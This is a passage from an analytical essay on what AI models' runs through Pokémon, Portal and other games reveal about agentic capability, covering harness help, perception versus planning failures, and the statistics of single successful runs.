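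Ashok and colleagues found that leading models answered questions about progress through *Red* and *Crystal* almost perfectly, which favors public text as the explanation. But these questions were too easy to separate the models, and Hu's more obscure ones might do so.

Even a good quiz could miss training on Pokémon if all three companies had done it, because their models would do equally well, just as if none had. Adding questions about another game would help, as long as players have written about it just as much and no company has used it as a showcase. Suppose Fable 5 correctly answers 90 percent of the *FireRed* questions and 70 percent of the others, while a rival of similar size gets 75 and 70 percent. Fable 5 scores 20 points higher on *FireRed* than on the other game, and the rival scores 5 points higher. The extra 15 points would need an explanation specific to Anthropic.

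A quiz also tests only what a model can state. A company could let a model practice *FireRed* millions of times, rewarding it for each badge, and improve its play without teaching it many facts. To detect that, testers would have to compare its play in the showcase game with its play in closely related games. Fable 5's failure to get past an early road in *Crystal* is some evidence against broad training on Pokémon games, but it doesn't rule out training on *FireRed* alone.

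Hu went further, concluding from the Team Rocket hack that any special training Fable 5 had received did not transfer at all to a game it had never seen. The run can't show this, because such training might have helped Fable 5 win its battles there. Measuring the training's effect would require comparing Fable 5 with a copy that hadn't received it, which only Anthropic could make.

### Which games get announced

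The Information reports that Hershey chose Pokémon partly on a whim. Claude 3.0 Sonnet, the first model he tried, couldn't get the game going. This suggests that he didn't pick the game to make Claude look good.

Pokémon became a more questionable test of models once the game was famous. Hu points out that GPT's *Red*, Gemini's *Blue* and Claude's *FireRed* all take place in Kanto, one of the most thoroughly documented regions in any video game. The companies may have stayed with Kanto so that people could compare results. But because the three games share nearly the same map, the three successes are not independent evidence that models can play long games.

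Choosing which game to showcase after seeing the results is a bigger problem. Suppose a model without much agentic capability has a 10 percent chance of finishing any given long game, because a few happen to suit it. A company that tests the model on ten games has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one success to announce, even if the model plays each game only once. No public evidence shows that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google did this. They could remove the doubt by naming a game before testing the model on it, or by letting an outsider choose.

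### Thinner harnesses

Defenders of game results point out that harnesses have provided less help as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet struggled even with game-state data, a navigation tool and a second Claude to help it. Fable 5 finished *FireRed* with what Anthropic calls a minimal, vision-only harness. If harnesses were mainly responsible for the results, removing these aids should have made the results worse.

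This is a strong reply to the claim that engineers account for the progress, and memory is a good example. Hu describes an Anthropic post on harnesses that compares how two models used the same kind of note files in Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders, three badges and a file of lessons from its own failures. The harness let both models keep notes, so the improvement in the notes came from the model.

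Comparisons between model generations are still messy, because harnesses became more helpful in some ways and less helpful in others. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* includes the view that Opus 4.7's win showed unambiguous improvement, but that the model probably needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. The harness presumably let it make more presses per turn, so it looked faster when progress was measured in turns. An older model might have used the extra presses to make more mistakes.

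Thin harnesses can also contain lessons from earlier runs. Hu's prompt is only about 350 words long and includes nothing about types or routes, but it warns the model that its notes are guesses and may be wrong. Hu added this warning, which would be useful in almost any long task, after a small model wrote that all movement directions fail and then acted on that note for more than 1,800 turns. The prompt also explains that the opening film repeats until the player presses a button, advice that is useful only in a game.

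### Whether the help carries over

Another reply is that agents used for real work also have harnesses. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran describes trying to get Claude to build complete applications without human intervention. Earlier work on harnesses had raised Claude's performance well above its baseline. A test of the bare model would therefore measure a setup that no customer would use.

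As the reply says, it can be reasonable to test a model together with its harness, but the harness should then resemble the one the model would use at work. Note files, summaries and a second model that checks the first could all be useful in an office, unlike a list of passable tiles, an agent specialized in boulder puzzles or a guide to *Pokémon Red*.

Testers can check whether a harness is tuned to one task by freezing it and measuring how much it helps on a second. The Duke harness for ARC-AGI-3 failed this check because it helped Opus 4.6 on one game but not on another. OpenAI's memory features, however, raised GPT-6 Astra's score across dozens of different games, and Codex gives programmers similar features. A game result that depends on general memory tools is therefore better evidence of how a model would perform at work than one that depends on a map of the game.

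An employer might object that companies also build tools for particular jobs. A firm that processes the same kind of invoice 10,000 times can pay an engineer to watch the model fail and fix the harness, much as the Gemini engineer did. A heavily assisted Pokémon run fairly represents what that firm plans to do, although the relevant result is how well the model and engineer perform together.

The comparison fails for a job that comes up only once. If an engineer spends 200 hours adapting a harness to process 10,000 invoices, the adaptation takes 72 seconds per invoice. If the engineer spends those 200 hours on a single database migration that a person could do by hand in 150, the adaptation takes longer than the job itself. The *Pokémon Blue* result would be more informative about such jobs if it included the hours the engineer spent on the harness.

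## Failures of perception mistaken for failures of planning

Engineers gave the 2025 models coordinates and lists of passable tiles because the models read the screen badly. Without that help, a model can have a sound plan and still walk into a wall it did not see, so its performance in the game may understate its agentic capability.

### From the screen to a button press

Suppose a model playing Pokémon must move its character from inside a house to the next town. It has to get four things right, and each depends on the ones before it.

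- From pixels to objects: the model recognizes that the patch at the bottom of the picture is a doormat and the brown block is a table.
- From objects to a map: it works out where these things are in relation to each other and to what it saw on earlier screens, so that it knows the town lies north of the house.
- From a map to a plan: it decides to leave by the doormat, walk around the house and head north.
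- From a plan to a button press: it sends the right command, such as four presses of "down" when three would stop short of the door.

Perception clearly includes the first of these links and planning clearly includes the third. People disagree about the map.

A final score measures perception and planning together. Suppose model A reads the screen correctly 25 percent of the time and plans well 80 percent of the time, while model B reads correctly 80 percent of the time and plans well 25 percent of the time. If these chances are independent, both models get past an obstacle on 20 percent of attempts, and their scores don't show that A is the better planner. Giving both models a correct written description of each screen would raise A's success rate to 80 percent and B's to only 25 percent.

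Real scores hide the same kind of difference. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) asked models to finish ten games from the 1990s using only the screen image and a short description of the aims and controls. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 0.48 percent. It completed 4.8 percent of *Kirby's Dream Land* and scored zero in the other nine games.

Sample clips from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the zeros had different causes. In *Civilization I*, Gemini 2.5 Pro made bad military decisions and quickly lost to Napoleon, which looks like poor planning. In *The Incredible Machine*, a puzzle game about placing objects precisely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble controlling the cursor. In *Link's Awakening*, Gemini wandered around looking for the hero's sword, and any of the four links could have caused the failure.

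The games also ran in real time, so a model could fail just by answering too slowly. Zhang and colleagues made a second version that pauses the game until the model answers. The best result rose only to 1.6 percent, so the models had other serious problems. All these figures describe 2025 models. The project's leaderboard lists nothing newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no scores for 2026 models seem to have appeared by early December.

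### Four days around a gym

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader in *Pokémon Red*. The way to the building is blocked by a small tree, which the player must remove with a move called Cut. The model spent about four days, or 8,000 reasoning steps, circling the top of the gym looking for an opening.

| What the model needed to do | What happened |
|---|---|
| See that one shape beside the path was a tree that could be cut | It walked past the tree in plain view, then noticed it minutes later on the way back |
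| Know that Cut opens the way | It knew that Cut was involved, but tried to cut through the gym's roof |
| Remember which parts of the circle it had searched | It kept walking the same circle |
| Infer that, with no open path, the way in had to lead through an obstacle | It went on looking for an open path |

Poor perception alone can't explain the four days, though the table could be read as showing that the model couldn't recognize the tree. The model eventually gave up, played another part of the game, and came back more than 13,000 steps later. It then found the tree almost immediately, although neither the tree's appearance nor the model had changed.

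One regular viewer of the stream thought Claude often ignored things on the screen that it wasn't looking for. While searching for an open path, it treated the tree as part of the barrier. People make similar mistakes. In one psychology experiment, many viewers counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

The same thing happened in the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze with floor tiles that send the character spinning across the room. The model had correctly identified that its goal was to the right, but the only way forward began with two tiles on the character's left. The character stood next to those tiles dozens of times, and the model seemed to detect them on fewer than five of those occasions. This added about 9,000 steps. The model also misidentified a gray wall as an elevator after searching for one for hours.

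These cases complicate the perception objection because the model's plan influenced what it saw. At the gym, the model probably overlooked the tree because it wrongly assumed there must be an open path. A better planner would have questioned that assumption after a few laps. Better perception would have helped too, since a model that reliably listed everything on the screen would have listed the tree even without looking for one. A tester could separate the two causes by telling the model in text that a cuttable tree stands two tiles to the left. If the model kept circling, its planning would be at fault.

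Models' vision had already improved a lot by then. In early 2025, models had trouble telling the three starting Pokémon apart on the screen and sometimes accepted the wrong one. Opus 4.5 told them apart easily, recognized gyms and shops as soon as they appeared, and got through Mt. Moon with little trouble. But it also kept better notes, so better vision doesn't explain all of the improvement.

### Repairing one link at a time

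The benchmark *lmgame-Bench* has a harness with separate parts for perception, memory and reasoning, which researchers can switch on or off. The perception part turns the game image into text, either a grid of characters or a list such as "Block at (2,3), Player at (4,5)". The memory part stores past states, actions and rewards and has the model reflect on its mistakes.

The researchers built these parts because models did poorly without them. In slides on *lmgame-Bench*, they report that Gemini repeatedly misread even simple boards. Its play was sometimes hard to distinguish from chance. On the benchmark's leaderboard, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,025 in *Super Mario Bros.*, where random play averaged 987.

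Models beat random play more often with the harness than without it, but this doesn't show how much of the gain came from better perception, because the harness could also help with memory. Testing each part alone and then both together would show more, though the gain might still not divide neatly between them. Suppose a model succeeds 10 percent of the time with no help, 15 percent with the perception part, 12 percent with the memory part and 60 percent with both. Most of the 50-point gain then comes from combining the parts, perhaps because remembering boards accurately is of little use if the model misread them.

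The perception module of *lmgame-Bench* either reads the game state directly or has a language model describe the picture. Only direct reading ensures that the description is right. If the model describes the board wrongly, the player still fails because of bad perception, even though it receives only text.

Some information never reaches the model. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the model sends a command such as "jump for 10 frames" and gets one picture when the action ends. If Mario is in mid-air in that picture, it doesn't show how high he jumped. A person who saw only those pictures would also struggle to time the next jump.

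The researchers also considered using *Pokémon Red* as a test, but concluded that its battles were too easy and that navigating from raw images was too hard. Neither part of the game was a good measure of planning for 2025 models.

### Five hundred short tasks

Another way to isolate perception is to set tasks that need hardly any planning. The short-task test by Ashok and colleagues has 500 such tasks from ten Game Boy games, including "Talk to the farmer", "Open the coat pocket" and "Defeat Gym Leader Brock". Each task starts from a saved moment in a game. The model sees a small gray picture, presses one button at a time and has 75 steps. One of the researchers first completed every task from the same starting point, so none is impossible.

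The best of the five models tested, Gemini-3.6-Flash, completed an average of 49.3 percent. The others were GPT-5-Mini, Claude-4.5-Haiku and two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-VL-30B. None was among the strongest models available in 2026, so the result can't show how a model such as GPT-6 Astra would perform.

The models handled static menus fairly well. They did worse when they had to approach a person or object and interact with it, which requires standing on the right tile and facing the right way. Ashok and colleagues used an AI coding tool to classify Gemini-3.6-Flash's failures and checked some of the labels by hand. The model often misjudged positions and timed actions badly. It also repeated the same series of button presses, didn't know some games' rules, and coordinated badly with a supervising copy of itself.

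That supervisor wrote the plan and checked progress. After each failed attempt, it had to decide whether the plan was bad or the player had carried out a good plan badly, which is the same distinction the perception objection relies on. It could call a plan bad only by citing something on the screen that contradicted it. But the supervisor had the same visual perception as the player, so if the player mistook a wall for a door, the supervisor could make the same mistake and judge a hopeless plan to be sound.

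A smaller experiment with Gemma-4-31B on three games gives better evidence about planning. Ashok and colleagues compared a supervisor that only gave hints after failures with one that also divided the task into subgoals. The version with subgoals did better in 10 comparisons, worse in 9 and equally well in 8, so help with planning made no clear difference. One would expect this if something other than planning was limiting the model. Having the model describe how the screen changed after each press slightly raised the average completion rate, from 21.8 to 25.4 percent.

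Missing knowledge was part of the problem in some games. In *Deja Vu*, a detective game, the player has to select an eye icon before clicking on an object to inspect it. A model that sees everything perfectly can still fail if it doesn't know this. An automated player explored the games, and Gemma wrote guides based on what that player found. The guides raised Gemma's score in *Bomberman Pocket* from 72 to 88 percent but lowered it in both *Deja Vu* games, and the overall average hardly changed.

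Ashok and colleagues argue that developers' finished Pokémon runs depended on harnesses that read the game's memory, and that even leading models can't finish such a game without this kind of help. The evidence fits the smaller models they tested, but the general claim is wrong because Fable 5 had already finished *FireRed* from screenshots.

### *World of Warcraft* without pictures

A tester can also give the model data instead of pictures. In *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, Downing (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which never received a picture of the online role-playing game, cleared the starting area for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying.

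*GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村* (克雷西, 2026) describes how an open-source program called agent-wow connected the model to a private World of Warcraft server. Where a human player would see a boar running across the screen, Astra received a message with the boar's coordinates, direction, speed and health. Astra wrote a program that read 28 kinds of messages and kept an up-to-date description of the game world.

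It also built the other links. It took quest requirements and character locations from the server's database, which the developer compared to a person spending hours reading a fan guide. It wrote a second program that loaded the server's map of walkable ground and calculated routes. The developer had started all this with a single prompt.

The model then played sensibly. It sold junk, switched to better weapons, and visited a trainer to learn new skills before entering the last cave. It also collected both of the cave's quests first so it could do them in one trip. According to 克雷西, the prompt didn't tell it to do any of this.

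The run fits the perception objection, since Astra chose good actions without seeing the game. But it also had a map and the equivalent of a guide, so the result doesn't show how much difference the lack of images made. Nobody seems to have published a run in which Astra played the same area from screenshots. The area is also meant for beginners, and players have written about it since 2004.

Astra's map also marked ground as walkable in a few places where there should have been a wall, and the character walked straight through. A player looking at the screen might have gone around. Data from a game's server can therefore give a model options that an ordinary player would not notice, which makes such runs hard to compare with human play.

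### Getting lost in text

If poor visual perception were the main reason models get lost, they should find their way in games without pictures. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures from the 1980s. The game describes a place, the player types a command such as "go north", and the game describes what happens. People can need more than 30 hours to finish one.

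The test also ruled out some other explanations for poor performance. The model received the complete game history at every turn, so no details were lost through summarizing. It could return to any earlier point, so a fatal mistake did not end the run. Each run lasted up to 500 steps because longer ones brought little further progress.

| Model | Average progress without hints | Average progress with hints |
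|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |

The hints came from the official booklets sold to players, which are often cryptic and don't give a complete route. They nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, so much of its difficulty without them came from solving the puzzles. Even with the hints, it missed more than a quarter of the milestones on average.

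Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) describes models making mistakes in text adventures that resemble those in Pokémon. The models walked in loops, acted as if they had picked up items they hadn't, and repeated old actions more often as the history grew longer. In *Zork I*, they were wrong about which room they had dropped a matchbook in, and all the leading models had trouble with a well-known maze. In *Wishbringer*, most of them climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse their earlier directions.

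The cliff is the best counterexample to the perception objection. The model had no images to misread, and every direction it needed was in its history, yet it still got lost climbing down. The odd logic of 1980s puzzles might explain a low overall score, but it doesn't explain this failure, because the descent involves no puzzle. Poor perception therefore can't be the only reason that the models of 2025 got lost in games with pictures.

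These results are from August 2025, and newer models may do much better. They show that perception didn't explain all the navigation failures of that time, but they can't show how much it contributes to the failures of a 2026 model.

### Whether building a map is perception or planning

The failure at the cliff in *Wishbringer* falls in the disputed step between identifying objects and making a plan. The models identified each place and had a goal, but they didn't work out correctly how the places fit together.

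Failure to learn a building's layout can be called a failure of perception. People usually pick up the layout by looking around, without reasoning about it, and someone who doesn't may still plan well with a floor plan. Some runs support this view. In late 2025, GPT-5.1 finished *Pokémon Crystal* in 9,454 steps with a harness that drew a map as the model explored. Opus 4.5, which had no such map, had by then used 48,854 steps in *Pokémon Red* without finishing. The models and games differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

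Keeping track of where things are can also be called planning, or at least a necessary part of agentic capability. In a long task, an agent sees a little at a time and has to keep track of how the pieces fit together. A programmer reading one file after another has to remember which parts depend on which. Someone organizing an office move has to keep track of what has already left the old building. These tasks involve no pictures, but an agent that loses track of where things are will do them badly.

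A more useful way to judge a failure is to ask what would fix it. If a model finds its way once a tester accurately describes each screen in words, it was misreading the picture, which may not matter for text-based work. If it still gets lost, the problem will probably appear in other long tasks too. By this standard, the failure at the cliff counts against a model's agentic capability, but failing to see a gap in a row of ledges mostly doesn't.

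Harnesses often make failures of perception hard to distinguish from failures of planning because they compensate for both at once. A list of passable tiles on the current screen replaces only perception, while a map of everywhere the character has been also replaces remembering those places and working out how they connect. Success with the full map therefore doesn't show that perception was the model's only problem.

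### What the objection is worth after *FireRed*

The perception objection was strong in early 2025, when models could not reliably recognize a door, but it is weaker for a model that has finished a long game from screenshots alone. In the earlier example, a capable model with poor vision had a 20 percent chance of finishing, so failing to finish was almost no evidence against capability. If better vision raises that chance to 80 percent and the other figures stay the same, failing to finish multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 0.22, which is fairly strong evidence against it.

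But *FireRed* may exaggerate how well Fable 5 sees. A player who remembers where a building's door is needs less from the picture than one who has to find it. Fable 5 saw well enough to play *FireRed*, much of which it remembered, but it missed a gap in a ledge in *Crystal* and failed to recognize a Pokémon Center in the Team Rocket hack. When such a model fails in an unfamiliar game, poor perception is therefore a plausible explanation, and a tester should rule it out before attributing the failure to poor planning.

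Outside games, the importance of perception depends on the job. Many office programs are designed for people, so an agent may have to read a screen and click in the right place. An agent that misreads the screen can fail the task even if its plan is good. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. These are final scores too, so they don't show whether Astra's remaining failures came from misread screens or bad decisions.

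An agent can sometimes get the information it needs without reading the screen. *AI 玩遊戲不看畫面！GPT-6 Astra 讀網路封包通關《魔獸世界》獸人區* (林, 2026), an article on the *World of Warcraft* run, compares reading the game's network messages to working with data in a PDF or a spreadsheet. An agent that can query a company's customer database directly doesn't need to find the right button in a window. Such access isn't always available, and it can be risky to grant, since the window may be what stops users from changing records they shouldn't.

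Robots can't avoid perception in this way. A robot in a kitchen has to use its cameras to find the cup, remember what is behind the cupboard door, and move before the cup falls. Poor results in a vision-only game are more relevant to this kind of work, especially if the game runs in real time. However, a drawing on a 160-pixel-wide screen is very different from a camera image.

Programming and writing depend much less on reading pictures. One programmer who used Opus 4.5, the model that circled the gym, reported that it could write a thousand lines of good code in a day with a person reading its notes and making small corrections. The model had no such help at the gym. Its trouble with the tree was therefore weak evidence about the quality of its code, but it may have better indicated what would happen if nobody corrected a false assumption in its notes.

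## What a single run can show

On September 5, 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached the closing credits of *Portal* after almost 24 hours. The run shows that the model can finish the game, at least in the harness it used. It is much weaker evidence that the model would usually finish, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in five could have produced the same run.

Whether one success is enough evidence depends on how the model will be used. One success shows that a feat is possible. That may be enough for a customer who can recognize good results and discard bad ones, since a model that succeeds one time in five needs only five attempts on average. An employer who assigns a task once and can't easily check the result needs to know how often the model succeeds.

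### How little one success rules out

The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard tool in statistics, gives the range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with a set of results. If all *n* attempts succeed, the lower end of the 95 percent range is the rate *p* for which

*p*ⁿ = 0.025

The right-hand side is 0.025 because a 95 percent range leaves out 2.5 percent at each end.

| Attempts, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
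|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 36 | 90% |

The best guess at the success rate is higher than the lower bound. Someone who initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely should, after one success, give the next attempt a two-thirds chance of succeeding, but should still see a 25 percent chance that the true rate is below one half.

These figures assume that the tester reports every attempt. A model that succeeds one time in five has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a tester who reports only successes will usually have one to report. One success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate from 2.5 to 100 percent, while one success in ten attempts is compatible with rates from about 0.3 to 45 percent. Readers who don't know the number of attempts can't tell which range applies.

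This can happen even if nobody hides anything. Suppose ten enthusiasts each let the same model try a game once, and only one run succeeds. The enthusiast who ran it can truthfully say that the model won on its first attempt, and a news site wouldn't cover the other nine runs.

Comparing two single runs is even riskier. Suppose one model finishes a game 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. If each plays once, they get the same result 48 percent of the time, and only the weaker model finishes 16 percent of the time. Hu's single runs of *FireRed* and the Team Rocket hack have this weakness.

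### GPT-6 Astra's *Portal* run

CozyBlaze, the enthusiast behind the run, published the controller, the settings and cleaned session logs. *Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own* (Rocky, 2026) uses them to describe the run in detail. The run began at 5 p.m. in San Francisco on September 4 and lasted 23 hours and 43 minutes. CozyBlaze told Astra to complete the game, gave it no walkthrough or puzzle hints, and never took over the controls. The harness had no web search, browser or command line, so the model couldn't look up a solution. However, tbreak points out that it may still have remembered some solutions from public guides.

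In each round Astra received a screenshot 360 pixels high, along with the character's coordinates and the camera angle, so the run was not vision-only. Astra then wrote a plan for how far to turn, how long to walk, and when to jump or fire a portal. A plan could contain up to 1,000 steps and cover about 99 seconds of play. The harness unfroze the game, carried out the plan, froze the game again and sent back a new screenshot.

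According to tbreak, the game ran for only about two of the 24 hours. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* calls the freezing a clever workaround for the gap between a model's reasoning speed and the game's physics. Astra had to time its actions correctly within each plan, but it never had to think quickly.

Astra made 3,336 tool calls and used about 434.8 million tokens. About 98 percent of those were cached input, which is text that OpenAI's servers had already processed and that costs less to reuse. At OpenAI's prices for software developers, the run would have cost $571.18, or about 17 cents per call. CozyBlaze did not pay that amount because a $200-a-month subscription covered the run.

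A capacity problem at OpenAI interrupted the run, and when it resumed, Astra was in "Fast mode". Rocky doesn't say how far the model had got by then. The change didn't help Astra with the puzzles, but the result does come from two different settings.

Rocky, Tom's Hardware, Notebookcheck and tbreak don't report how many attempts CozyBlaze made, or whether Astra played parts of *Portal* while CozyBlaze was testing the controller, as would be normal when building one. Astra was a new model, so CozyBlaze probably had little time for many 24-hour attempts, but a failed attempt could have ended within an hour. The 2.5 percent lower bound applies if this was the only attempt, but the run is weaker evidence if it was the best of several.

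Repeating the run would be expensive for a hobbyist but not for an AI company. Ten runs would cost about $5,700 at developer prices. ARC Prize reports spending $26,000, enough for about 45 runs of *Portal*, on the ARC-AGI-3 test in which Astra scored 62.7 percent.

### Hours, steps and tool calls

Even if CozyBlaze had reported every attempt, nobody could say whether Astra's run was better than Gemini's or GPT-5's runs of Pokémon. Karten and colleagues ask, for example, whether Gemini 3 Pro completing a Pokémon game in 173 hours was better than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road, a cave near the end of *Pokémon Red*. Gemini got further, but a harness that reads the map can also help a model get further.

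Runs are also harder to compare because they measure steps in different units. A turn in Hu's *FireRed* run was about three button presses, while one tool call in the *Portal* run could set off more than a minute and a half of play. A model can therefore appear more efficient because its harness lets it do more per step.

Reports also treat steps as a measure of time. TweakTown described GPT-5 as three times faster than o3 at *Pokémon Red* because it needed about a third as many steps. If GPT-5 took longer over each step, it saved less time than the step counts suggest. According to TweakTown, GPT-5's run took just under a week of nonstop play, which works out to about a minute and a half per step.

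Dividing a model's completion time by a person's doesn't show which model is the better player. Gemini took about 16 times as long as an average player to finish *Pokémon Blue*. If a person finishes *Portal* in four hours, Astra took six times as long. But completion time also depends on how busy a company's servers are, as the interruption in the *Portal* run shows, and Gemini had a map of explored ground while Astra had none.

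### The PokéAgent speedrunning track

Testers have to fix the game, the finish line and the unit of measurement in advance to make results comparable. Karten and colleagues did this in the speedrunning track of the PokéAgent Challenge, where every system plays *Pokémon Emerald* until it beats the first gym leader, Roxanne. The track ranks systems by how many of the route's 15 milestones they reach, and ranks those that reach all 15 by time. The number of actions breaks ties. Each time a system sends button presses counts as one action, however many presses it sends.

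The rules also limit game-state data. Systems receive the picture and some facts about their own team, such as species, levels and health, but not the state of puzzles, the positions of moving obstacles or the list of items. Unlike in the *Portal* run, the game keeps running while a system thinks, so a system that reasons slowly loses time.

Six of the 22 teams with valid entries in the 2025 competition reached all 15 milestones. Karten and colleagues also ran five models in a single harness of their own, which could find routes, retrieve game knowledge and call specialized helpers for battles and gym puzzles.

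| Player | Time to beat Roxanne |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
| Average person | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Fastest team that relied on a language model to play | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, organizers' harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, organizers' harness | From 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

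The last row is the best available evidence on how much a single run can mislead. Sonnet 4.5 reached every milestone, but its slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same model, harness and game. Another model that needed 12 hours would look much faster than Sonnet 4.5 if compared with the slowest run, and much slower if compared with the fastest. These runs covered only the opening of the game. Over a whole game, the delays might partly average out, or an early mistake in the model's notes might make them grow.

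The ranking still depends on whether runs are measured by time or by number of actions. A team called Deepest came fifth by time but used the fewest actions, 649, while Heatz used 1,608. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro but took more actions. Time matters in a real-time game, and the number of actions matters more if each one uses up resources or carries risk.

The competition table ranks whole systems rather than models. Heatz used a language model to split the task into subgoals and write a program for each, then trained neural networks to imitate and improve on those programs. The resulting player was specialized for this stretch of *Emerald*. The organizers' runs compare models more directly because all five used the same harness, but that harness may suit some models better than others. Testing each model in several harnesses would show whether the ranking changes.

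In the challenge's other track, systems fight Pokémon battles against each other. A battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns, so testers can easily repeat it. Karten and colleagues required at least 250 games in the qualifying rounds and played the finals as best-of-99 matches. With 250 independent games, a measured win rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Although nobody would rank two battlers on one game each, people routinely rank systems on one run each when runs last for days.

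### Thousands of decisions in one run

Defenders of single runs object that the arithmetic counts a whole playthrough as one coin toss. Astra made 3,336 tool calls in *Portal* and had to solve one room after another. A model relying only on luck would have failed long before the end.

*Portal* has 19 numbered test chambers before its final escape. If each one were an independent test of equal difficulty, 19 successes out of 19 would put the lower bound on the chance of solving a chamber at 82 percent, far above 2.5 percent. But the lower bound on the chance of solving all 19 would then be 0.82 to the 19th power, which is again about 2.5 percent. We learn more about Astra's skill in a typical chamber by counting chambers, but nothing more about how often it would finish the game.

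The decisions are also correlated. A false belief in a model's notes can spoil hundreds of turns, as Kimi K3's repeated errand did in *FireRed*, and one good idea can carry a model through several rooms. If any two of *n* decisions have a correlation of *r*, they are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent decisions for estimating how well the model plays on average. With 3,336 decisions and a correlation of 0.01, that is about 97 independent decisions. With a correlation of 0.1, it is only ten, and a run of any length could never be worth more than ten. Ten separate runs would be worth about 100. Nobody seems to know the real correlation in long games, and it probably varies with how far apart the decisions are, so these numbers show only why a second run can add more than doubling the length of the first.

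A long run is still much better evidence than a short one of what a model can do. It shows how the model behaves when it is stuck, but not how often it would stay stuck in other runs.

### Successive models on one stream

Successive Claude models have played *Pokémon Red* on the Claude stream in similar conditions, which provides another kind of repetition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges in its best run. Opus 4.5 won all eight and was working on the boulder puzzles of Victory Road after about 230,000 steps. Opus 4.7 finished the game. All three had the same starting point and goal, and the public could see the failures as well as the win.

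A series like this is better evidence of progress than any of its runs alone. If three models were equally good, their results would rank in order of release by luck one time in six. For five models, the chance would be one in 120. But the harness changed between models, so some of the improvement may come from the harness. The series also doesn't give the success rate of any one model.

A run can also end while the model is still making progress, because the stream moves on when Anthropic releases a new model. Viewers often declared Opus 4.5's run doomed and asked the developer to step in, but the model then got through by itself, sometimes after weeks. Counting every unfinished run as a failure would therefore underestimate what a model could do with more time. Reporting how far the model got within a stated number of steps would be fairer.

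### What a report on a run should include

Readers can settle some of the remaining doubts by checking a run's logs. Hu published a video of the full Team Rocket run with a cost counter and the model's reasoning beside the picture, so anyone can see where the model got lost. Logs can also show human help, facts the model used before the game revealed them, and lucky wins. But the log of a successful run doesn't include the failed attempts, so the person who ran the model has to report those separately.

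Five items would make most runs much easier to interpret. The table applies them to the press accounts of the *Portal* run.

| Item | What the accounts of the *Portal* run give |
|---|---|
| Attempts, including abandoned ones and practice on the same game | No number |
| Interventions by people, and changes during the run | One interruption, then a switch to Fast mode |
| Harness: what the model saw, which tools it had, whether the game paused | A full description, with public code |
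| Cost in money, time and actions, with each unit defined | $571.18, 23 hours 43 minutes, 3,336 tool calls |
| Failures, such as deaths, reloads and long detours | No list, though the public logs may show them |

CozyBlaze published more of this information than Anthropic, which published very little for Fable 5's *FireRed* run. The most useful addition for both wins would be the number of attempts. It can be reported in one sentence, and without it readers can't tell whether a win was one success in one attempt or one in ten.

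The number of attempts means most if the tester fixes it beforehand. A tester could announce five attempts, set a limit on steps or cost for each, and publish all five results. Otherwise it is tempting to keep trying until the model wins, or to relabel a bad attempt as a test of the equipment.

Sometimes there is a good reason to leave an attempt out. When METR tested whether an AI agent could build two card games, its researcher described the agent's first attempt at *Slay the Spire* but its second at *Balatro*. The researcher explains in the note that the first *Balatro* had such a clumsy interface that they rewrote the instructions and ran the task again. Because the note includes this, readers can disagree with the choice and know that the second attempt had clearer instructions.

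## Whether games demand the persistence and error recovery of long real tasks

A model playing *Pokémon Red* spends much of its time on small practical problems, such as working out why a door won't open or whether it has already searched a floor. Defenders of game tests argue that long jobs consist largely of similar problems, and that the fifth premise, that the demands of games match those of real work, is therefore mostly true.

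Their argument starts with memory. Over thousands of steps, the harness repeatedly clears the model's context, leaving only the model's notes and summaries. The model still has to keep track of its goal and what it has already tried. Some of its notes will be wrong, and it has to detect the errors without being told, then try something else. A model that spends a month moving a company's billing program to a new database would have to do all of this. It might, for example, record that it has copied a table when half the rows are missing. Catching that mistake should take the same skill as catching a wrong note about a game.

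Short tests can't measure error recovery well, because they end before a model can act on a mistake for days. A long game allows enough time for that, and the public can watch. David Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "spends less time stuck on assumptions" than its predecessors. The model could still act on a bad guess for hours, but earlier models would have done so almost indefinitely.

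Claude's escape from Mt. Moon is a good example of what defenders have in mind. On its third run, the model deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, because a defeat would move it out of the cave to a Pokémon Center. Nobody had programmed this trick. The model then deleted its notes on the cave without checking where it had ended up.

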